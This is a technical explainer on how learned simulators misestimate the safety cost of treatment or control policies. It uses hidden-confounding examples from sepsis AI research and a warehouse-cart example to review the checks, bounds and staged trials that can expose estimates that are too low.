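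Physiological simulators use equations instead of a learned model. A model of diabetes, for example, can describe how quickly the gut absorbs sugar and how insulin removes it from the blood. If the equations come from laboratory experiments, they don't depend on which patients doctors chose to treat. But they can still be wrong, and fitting their constants to hospital records can make them depend on those choices.

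### When doctors know more than the record

A hidden confounder is a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the data. Suppose half of 10,000 patients are frail, which doctors can see but don't record. Without a certain drug, 4% of robust patients and 20% of frail ones die. The drug raises both risks by half, to 6% and 30%. Doctors suspect it harms frail patients, so they give it to 90% of the robust patients and 10% of the frail ones.

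Of the 5,000 patients who received the drug, 4,500 were robust and 500 were frail. The number of deaths among them is

$$4{,}500\times 0.06+500\times 0.30=420,$$

or 8.4%. A model that can't see frailty learns this figure as the risk of treatment, so it estimates that 8.4% would die under a policy that gives everyone the drug. The true figure is 18%. Overall, 13.4% of patients died under the doctors' own choices, so the new policy looks much safer than current practice when it is really more dangerous.

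With $u$ for frailty, the model learns the left-hand side below, but the policy's safety cost is the right-hand side:

$$\sum_u P(\text{death}\mid \text{drug},u)\,P(u\mid\text{drug})\;\neq\;\sum_u P(\text{death}\mid \text{drug},u)\,P(u).$$

The left-hand side uses the mix of patients who received the drug in the past, and the right-hand side uses the mix who would receive it under the new policy. Increasing the number of records from 10,000 to 10 million would reduce the standard error of the 8.4% from about 0.4 percentage points to about 0.01, but the estimate would still be 8.4%. Testing on held-back records wouldn't reveal the error either, because 8.4% of the treated patients in those records also died. Recording frailty would solve the problem, because the model could then learn the 6% and 30% death rates separately.

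The error can also go the other way. Suppose a different drug cuts both risks by a quarter, and doctors give it to 90% of the frail patients and 10% of the robust ones. It now looks harmful, because most of the patients who received it were already in danger:

| Policy | Harmful drug: estimate | Harmful drug: truth | Helpful drug: estimate | Helpful drug: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 8.4% | 18% | 13.8% | 9% |
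| Treat no one | 18.4% | 12% | 5.6% | 12% |

For the helpful drug, the estimated safety cost is too high for a policy that treats everyone and too low for one that treats no one. If doctors save a treatment for the sickest patients, a learned simulator tends to make withholding it look safer than it is.

### A policy that gives no drugs

Something like this may have happened with the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues used their model to find a policy but estimated its value by reweighting real patients' records rather than by running rollouts in the model. Using records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, they got a median estimate of 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 (death) to 100 (survival).

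The researchers had also built 500 versions of the model and estimated the value of giving no fluids or vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues point out that in most versions this policy scored higher than the doctors did, which is implausible for patients with sepsis. They attribute this to the way the model represents patients, the large share of healthier patients in the data, and the reweighting, which gives almost no weight to cases where the AI and the doctors disagree. Unmeasured differences in severity could also contribute, but the comparison can't separate these causes.

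Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system using data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Their best policy had an estimated value equivalent to 30% mortality, compared with 40% among the real patients. But for one patient, the policy recommended no treatment during a 15-hour period, even though the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of that time. The original code was unavailable and they used 1-hour steps, so the original policy may not have done the same.

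Komorowski and colleagues also report that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI's recommendations. This is weak evidence for the policy, because doctors' doses probably match the recommendations most often for stable patients who need little treatment, and those patients usually survive anyway.

### Missing measurements, endings and treatments

Hospital staff measure a patient when they have a reason to, so the timing of a test contains information. If a nurse checks blood sugar every four hours, a dangerous drop that reverses between checks won't appear in the record, and a simulator fitted to that record would predict too few drops. If nurses instead test mainly when a patient is sweating or confused, low values will be overrepresented, and a simulator that treats the measurements as typical will predict too many.

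Summarizing the record in 4-hour steps causes another problem. Vasopressors work almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover with treatment within one step. As Jeter and colleagues note, the summary may then show normal blood pressure together with a vasopressor, and the model can't learn that the drug ended an emergency. The simulator *medDreamer* (2025) has a component for irregular and missing measurements, which may better represent the patient's recorded condition but can't recover unrecorded bedside observations.

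Discharge is also an ambiguous outcome, because a patient may die soon after going home. In the AI Clinician's development data, 11.3% of patients died in hospital, but 18.9% died within 90 days. A simulator that counts every discharge as survival would miss roughly 40% of the deaths in that period.

Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019), in *Sepsis World Model*, trained one network to predict the patient's next state, a second to predict the end of the stay, and a third to predict whether it ended in death or release. The third was right 87% of the time, but always predicting release would be right 89% of the time in a cohort where 11.3% of patients die in hospital. When the researchers trained treatment policies in the simulator, the simulated stays were unrealistically short, probably because the second network had overfitted. Policies rewarded only for survival also chose nearly the same treatment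 every time.

Many combinations of patient state and treatment are rare in the records. The AI Clinician's training data contained at most about 246,000 four-hour steps for 18,750 pairs of state and treatment. That is an average of about 13 steps per pair, and doctors used some treatments more often than others. In the test hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time and the AI policy would have given them 30% of the time, so it would often have chosen the less common treatments.

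### Replaying individual patients

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) tested a learned model in a simulated hospital, where they could check its answers. Each patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and blood sugar. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes blood sugar fluctuate. Patients go home when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and they die if at least three signs are abnormal at once. The simulated doctors know everything about the patient and choose the best treatment 95% of the time and a random alternative the other 5%.

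The researchers generated 1,000 patient records, removed the blood sugar and diabetes variables, fitted a model by counting transitions, and searched it for the best policy. This policy scored higher than the doctors' policy in both rollouts and reweighted records, but it did worse when they ran it in the artificial hospital. The hidden variables could have caused this, but so could the small sample, because the search could have selected a policy that scored well due to errors from having only 1,000 records.

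To find out what had gone wrong, Oberst and Sontag asked what would have happened to each recorded patient under the new policy. Their method treats each random transition as a competition between the possible next states. If state $j$ has probability $p_j$, the patient moves to

$$s'=\arg\max_j\,(\log p_j+g_j),$$

where the $g_j$ are independent random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, which makes each state win with exactly its probability $p_j$. For a recorded patient, the method draws values of $g_j$ that are consistent with what really happened. It keeps those values, changes the treatment, which changes the $p_j$, and works out the new result.

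Suppose 20% of similar patients die with a treatment and 30% die without it. Under this method, a patient who died with the treatment would also have died without it. A patient who survived with it would have had a 12.5% chance of dying without it, since the extra deaths, 10% of all patients, must come from the 80% who survived.

In about 10% of the records, the patient died but the model predicted the new policy would probably have saved them. One of these patients repeatedly had dangerously low blood sugar at times when the new policy would have stopped treatment. All five simulated replays ended with the patient going home. The model had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops while heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen are normal. The doctors could see blood sugar, so they presumably stopped treatment mostly when it was normal too.

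A doctor reading this patient's chart would notice the mistake, but averaged over all patients, the replays underestimated the safety cost about as much as ordinary rollouts did. Reading charts helps only if the missing factor is recorded somewhere outside the model. The replays also assume a particular mechanism behind the transitions. No data can test that assumption, because a different mechanism with the same transition probabilities can produce a different replay for the same patient.

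### What the records can rule out

Even with unlimited records, a simulator can't be proved correct without assumptions about how doctors chose the treatments. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) explain that this follows from a basic result in causal inference. (A digital twin is a simulator meant to predict how a particular system responds to different actions.) The records alone don't determine how a sequence of treatments would have affected patients who didn't receive it. Researchers usually assume that doctors' choices depended only on recorded information and chance. A randomized trial makes this true by design, but it is rarely true of ordinary hospital records.

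The records can still limit the possible death rate. In the example of the harmful drug, 420 of the 10,000 patients received it and died, so at least 4.2% would die if everyone received it. The records don't show what the drug would have done to the 5,000 untreated patients, but if it had killed all of them, the death rate would be 54.2%. The true 18% and the model's 8.4% both lie within this range, so the records can't show that the model is wrong, though they would rule out a simulator that predicted 2%.

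The width of the range is the share of patients who did not receive the treatment in question, so if only 1% received a certain sequence of doses, the range is 99 percentage points wide. Cornish and colleagues narrow the range by looking at patients whose condition developed in a particular way, because doctors often treat such patients alike.

They used these ranges to test Pulse, an equation-based physiological simulator, against records from the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 patients with sepsis. They set aside 5% of the records to choose what to test, then checked 1,442 statements that would have to be true if Pulse were correct. After correcting for the number of tests, they found errors in ten physiological quantities. For example, Pulse consistently underestimated blood chloride and skin temperature, and overestimated sodium and glucose.

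Comparing simulated and recorded values alone would have been misleading. In one comparison of bicarbonate levels, Pulse was fairly close to the records, but the test showed that it was wrong. In another, it was further from them, but the test couldn't rule out that it was right. A simulator that passes every test may still be wrong, and the method can't estimate how many patients a treatment policy would kill.

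### Newer simulators and the missing trials

Researchers now use learned patient simulators to train treatment policies and to guide them during use. *medDreamer* trains a policy on real patient histories and then refines it on simulated ones. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that it reduced estimated mortality by 20.9% for sepsis patients and 16.0% for patients on ventilators, compared with doctors' treatment. These estimates come from existing records rather than from patients treated by the policy.

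In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on records from a set of 20,092 intensive-care stays. Their system, SepsisAgent, is a language model that proposes several treatments, gets a simulated response to each, and chooses one. The simulator returns the average predicted response, so rare bad reactions don't appear in the predicted vital signs the agent receives.

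The researchers evaluated policies on 725 held-out stays with three estimators based on reweighting, one of which was doubly robust. SepsisAgent scored about twice as high as the doctors on all three, but the results for other policies were less consistent:

| Policy | Doubly robust | Weighted importance sampling | Per-decision importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 |
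| AI Clinician | 5.98 | 9.94 | 9.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.17 | 9.09 | 13.98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 | 11.33 |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 |

The AI Clinician was better than the doctors on two measures and worse on the third. Giving Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model, access to the simulator halved its score on one measure and raised it on another, so whether the simulator appears to help depends on the measure. All three measures are also estimated from the same records, so a hidden confounder can bias them all.

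Wu and colleagues also counted extreme doses, using rules from *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which assessed the AI Clinician against four defined hazards in sepsis treatment. By these rules, 0.22% of SepsisAgent's choices were unsafe, compared with 0.54% of the doctors'. This check doesn't need a simulator and can catch obvious overdoses. But a dose within the normal range can still be wrong for a particular patient, and a doctor may have a good reason, not shown in the records, for giving an extreme one.

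Some researchers explicitly limit how their simulators should be used. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) warns against treating its simulated responses to alternative treatments as estimates of those treatments' effects. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) provides a simulator built from real records, but intends it only for comparing learning algorithms, not for studying or guiding treatment.

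Learned patient simulators may be better suited to hospital planning, because the question there is often how many beds patients will need rather than how a new dose will affect them. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) reports that one learned model matched purpose-built models in predicting total bed occupancy and whether it would rise or fall under new capacity and dispatch policies. It also reproduced the benefits found by replaying real patient histories. Hidden confounding could still matter if a shortage of beds changed which patients received care.

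None of these studies reports testing a learned simulator's safety estimate against a clinical trial. Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective trials in 2018, and the review *Medical world models* (2026) still says that policies derived from such models require prospective validation. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, also notes a lack of prospective outcome studies for AI models in this field.

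If 20% of patients die under usual care, a trial of a new policy would need about 1,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20.9% relative reduction in deaths, to 15.8%. A cheaper first test would be to simulate both groups of a finished trial, such as one comparing smaller and larger volumes of fluid, without using its results to build the simulator. If the simulator predicted the difference in deaths correctly, that would be good evidence that it is accurate for those two treatments in similar patients, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate for a policy that changes both fluids and vasopressors every four hours.

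## Which checks can expose an estimate that is too low?

Most checks on a learned model require only the model and the logs. These checks are good at finding errors where the behavior policy went. It is harder to find errors that matter only where the candidate policy would go, and doing so usually requires new data.

### Running the behavior policy in the model

The easiest check is to run the behavior policy in the model and compare its simulated cost with the average cost in the logs. This reveals gross faults. For example, if the cart's model has a 1% chance of wrongly ending the shift at each approach, the simulated shifts average 39.5 approaches instead of 50.

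The operator's logged cost is zero, and almost any model will reproduce that. The engineer should therefore also compare the model's stopping positions, brake wear at the end of a shift and number of approaches with the logs. Simulating a human operator requires a network that imitates him, so any mismatch may come from the imitation rather than the model.

Passing this check is only weak evidence that the estimate for the candidate policy is right. Liu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, explain that ordinary training on the logs minimizes an upper bound on the error for the behavior policy, but the resulting model may still be poor at evaluating another policy. The cart's model with a spread of 5 cm passes perfectly but puts the controller's safety cost at 0.16% instead of 2.1%. The check can also miss hidden confounding,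 as in the example of frail patients, where the simulator would reproduce the doctors' 13.4% death rate exactly.

### Predicting held-out episodes

A more demanding check uses whole episodes that the engineer kept out of training. The model starts from each episode's first state and simulates the rest many times, using the logged actions. If the model is right, about 5% of the real episodes should end outside the range of the middle 95% of their simulations.

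Comparing multi-step predictions with the operator's recorded runs can reveal errors that single-step tests miss. In the earlier example of a cart in an aisle, a constant tilt pushes the cart sideways, but the model draws a new push at every step. Each single-step prediction has the correct spread of 1 cm, yet after 50 steps 78% of the real runs would lie outside the model's 95% range. This test still covers only the operator's actions and the states they led to.

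For a safety cost, the predicted probabilities matter most near the violation boundary. Since the logs contain few violations, it's tempting to test a milder event instead. Suppose again that the cart's wheels slip on 1% of approaches, which increases the spread from 5 cm to 15 cm, and that the model has fitted one normal distribution to all the stops:

| Stop is past the aim by more than | Real frequency | Model's prediction |
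|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 15 cm | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| 20 cm | 0.094% | 0.006% |

At 10 cm, the model seems to overestimate the real frequency slightly. At 20 cm, the distance from the controller's aim to the line, it predicts about a sixteenth of the real frequency.

Held-out tests can also give more weight to the data that matter for the candidate. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) recommends weighting the test errors by how much more probable the logged actions are under the candidate policy than under the policy that produced the log. If the operator aimed for 0.8 m on one approach in 20, a single-step test with this weighting would use only those approaches, and it would have no data if he never aimed for 0.8 m.

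### How far the rollouts stray from the logs

A coverage check measures what share of the simulated steps are unlike anything in the logs. One method is to measure the distance from each simulated state and action to the nearest logged ones. Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification*, use a ratio instead. Let $\hat\rho(s,a)$ be the share of time that the candidate spends at a state-action pair in the model, and $\hat\mu(s,a)$ the estimated share in the logs. The uncovered share of the rollouts is

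$$U=P_{(s,a)\sim\hat\rho}\left(\frac{\hat\rho(s,a)}{\hat\mu(s,a)}>\zeta\right),$$

where $\zeta$ is a cutoff that the evaluator chooses. With a cutoff of 10, wet floors count as uncovered if they make up 20% of the simulated approaches but only 1% of the logged ones. Dong and colleagues use $U$ in a cautious bound on a policy's value, which assumes the largest possible error wherever coverage is poor.

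The uncovered share $\hat\rho$ is computed from the model, so it requires no new data from the real system. A high value is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but a low value is much less informative because a wrong model can underestimate the share.

Suppose the operator aimed for 0.8 m on 50 logged approaches. In reality, each such approach has a 1% chance of knocking the cart's position sensor out of line, after which the cart often overshoots. There is a 60% chance that the log contains no such event. In that case, the model may keep the sensor in line in every rollout, so every simulated step has close neighbors in the log and the check finds no uncovered steps. With the real controller, the sensor would go out of line in about 40% of shifts, and 21% of approaches would begin in a state that the log doesn't contain.

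### Fitting the model to the candidate policy

Several methods train or correct the model specifically for the candidate policy. They take more work than a check, but a large change in the estimate after such a correction suggests the original estimate may be unreliable.

Representation balancing, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains a network to turn each state into an internal representation and predict from that. Leaving out a penalty for complexity, training minimizes

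$$R_{\text{all}}+R_{\text{match}}+\sum_t \alpha_t D_t.$$

$R_{\text{all}}$ is the prediction error on all the logged data. $R_{\text{match}}$ is the error on episodes whose actions have so far matched the candidate's, reweighted to make up for their small number. $D_t$ measures how much the representations at step $t$ differ between episodes that still match the candidate and those that have just stopped matching, and $\alpha_t$ sets its weight. When $D_t$ is small, what the model learns from one group should carry over better to the other.

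In a pole-balancing task with about 190 steps per episode, this reduced the typical error in the estimated return from 0.75 for an ordinary model to 0.41. Without $R_{\text{all}}$, the error was 41.8, probably because so few long episodes match the candidate throughout. In a simulator of HIV treatment, the relative error fell only from 6.7% to 6.2%. The behavior policies in these tests chose the candidate's action at least 80% of the time. But if the cart's operator aims for 0.8 m on one approach in 20, only one shift in 400 still matches the controller after two approaches.

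Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, start from the error in the estimate itself. In terms of cost, their loss is

$$L(w,V,\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[w(s,a)\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat p}[V(\hat s)]-V(s')\big)\Big].$$

Here $w$ is how much more often the candidate reaches a state-action pair than that pair appears in the logs, and $V$ is the cost still to come from a state. With the right $w$ and $V$, the error in the estimate is exactly $\gamma L$. Since both are unknown, the method considers a set of possible pairs $(w, V)$ and chooses the model whose largest $|L|$ over that set is smallest. If the set contains a suitable $(w, V)$, and the logs cover everywhere the candidate goes, the error is at most $\gamma$ times that largest value. The model can be wrong about details that don't affect the cost. Voloshin and colleagues report better estimates than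 earlier model-based methods gave.

But a loss that targets the cost can't make up for violations missing from the log. On the last approach of a shift, the cart's $V$ is 1 past the line and 0 before it. If no logged approach crossed the line, $V(s')$ is always 0 in that data, and the loss is smallest for a model that predicts no violations. With this $V$, a model with the false spread of 5 cm would score better than one with the true spread of 6 cm.

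The minimax approach can also be too pessimistic when no available model is right everywhere, because it guards against errors in states the candidate policy would never visit. Dong and colleagues therefore choose a model for each policy and require it to be accurate only in the states that policy visits. If the controller will carry only heavy loads, a model that is wrong about light ones may be good enough.

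In a simple control problem where each model was accurate in only part of the state space, their method picked the best policy, while minimax model learning picked a worse one. On four of five standard datasets for two simulated robots, one of the two versions of their method chose the policies with the highest average return. Results varied widely between runs. These tests measured the choice of policy rather than the accuracy of its estimated value.

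Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, leave the model alone and reweight its rollouts. They train a classifier to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones that start from the same logged states and actions. With equal numbers of both, if $k$ is the classifier's probability that a transition is real, its weight is

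$$\hat w=\frac{k}{1-k}.$$

The weight of a rollout is the product of the weights of its steps. Grover and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with these returns over 100 steps:

| Robot task | True return | Model's estimate | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 36.7 | 100.4 | 25.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 241.7 | 204.0 | 217.8 |
| HumanoidStandup | 14,170 | 8,417 | 9,372 |

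The model's estimate was far too high in one task and too low in the other two. Reweighting improved all three, but the last estimate was still a third too low.

A simulated stop at 1.0 m should get a weight of about 10 to correct the cart model's spread from 5 cm to 6 cm. The classifier could learn this weight only from real stops near the edge, and the operator's logs contain almost none. If the model never simulates a violation, there are no simulated violations to reweight.

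### Intervals from resampled logs

The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular data. Hanna and colleagues apply it to learned models:

1. Draw episodes at random from the log, with replacement, until the new log is as large as the original.
2. Fit a model to the new log and estimate the candidate's cost with rollouts.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the estimates.
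4. Take the 1,900th as an approximate 95% upper limit on the cost.

Hanna and colleagues worked with reward, so they computed lower limits. In two simulated tasks, the limits were wrong at about the intended rate of 5% or less, except with extremely little data, and they were tighter than limits from reweighting alone. But when the model had the wrong form, the limit in one task settled at an overly pessimistic value that more data didn't correct. Hanna and colleagues warned that a bias in the other direction would make the method unsafe. They also derived a bound on the bias but found it too loose to add to the interval.

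The result also depends on the model's assumptions where it has no data. In one task, a car had to get up a hill and lost a point at every step until it did. For actions missing from the log, the model kept the car where it was, which was a pessimistic assumption. The same assumption would be optimistic for the warehouse cart, because a cart that doesn't move can't cross the line.

Resampling can't produce a violation that isn't in the log. If the earlier log of 200 wet approaches contains no violations, neither does any of the 2,000 resampled logs. For a model that counts violations, the 95% upper limit is then zero, and fitting a separate model to half of the log wouldn't help.

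The rule of three gives a more honest limit. If the violation rate is $q$, the chance of no violations in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 200 wet approaches, the upper limit is 1.5% per approach. Over a shift with 20 such approaches, this limit gives a safety cost of up to 26%, while the true value is 2.0%.

The trials have to be real, independent and relevant to the candidate. A million violation-free model rollouts bound only the model's own violation rate. If the operator has driven 5,000 shifts without a violation, his rate is probably below 0.06% per shift, but that bound doesn't apply to a controller that aims elsewhere. In the position sensor example, 50 approaches at 0.8 m without damage are still consistent with a 6% chance of damage per approach, so having close neighbors in the log is not enough.

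An evaluator who still has doubts can report a worst-case bound, which distributionally robust methods such as those in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) are designed to provide. Another option is to combine the model with reweighted logs, as Hanna and colleagues do in a second version of their bootstrap.

### What new observations can add

Once a system is running, every step tests the model, even if nothing goes wrong. In Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone experiment, the networks' disagreement stayed low although the model was wrong. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares the state the model predicted with the state it infers from the next camera image. This prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone. The filter then considered a wider range of possible next states, judged the action by the worst of them, and steered away from the obstacle in time.

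They also replayed recorded movements on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin. When the camera images reached the model late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing one.

This method detects errors during operation rather than estimating a safety cost in advance. Its guarantee is also modest. With the settings used for the real arm, prediction errors could exceed the filter's allowance on up to 45% of steps, plus an amount that shrinks in longer runs, and this limit holds for only 75% of runs. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene.

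A small staged trial can use the same kind of comparison before full deployment. Measuring where the cart stops is much faster than counting violations, which requires about 300 shifts without one to check a 1% budget. Suppose the controller makes 100 approaches over two shifts, aiming for 0.8 m. If the true spread is 6 cm, a standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 83% chance of rejecting the model's spread of 5 cm. Waiting for the first violation would take about 2,300 approaches on average.

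At the real dock, those two shifts would have a 4% chance of a violation. The warehouse could start on an open floor with a painted line, but it would have to lay a steel plate there, because the stops might scatter by only 5 cm on bare floor. At the dock, the controller could aim for 0.6 m, then 0.7 m, then 0.8 m, and go back if the stops scatter more than the model predicts. Aiming for 0.7 m with a spread of 6 cm would cause a violation in only about one shift in 70,000. If the plate extends that far, the stops at this stage would already show the wider spread.

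A trial of this size can show that the model is wrong, but not that the controller meets its budget. If the 100 stops have a measured spread of 6 cm and stops are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true spread is 5.3 to 7.0 cm, which corresponds to a safety cost between about 0.4% and 10%. If the wheels slip on 1% of approaches, the trial has a 37% chance of including no slips.
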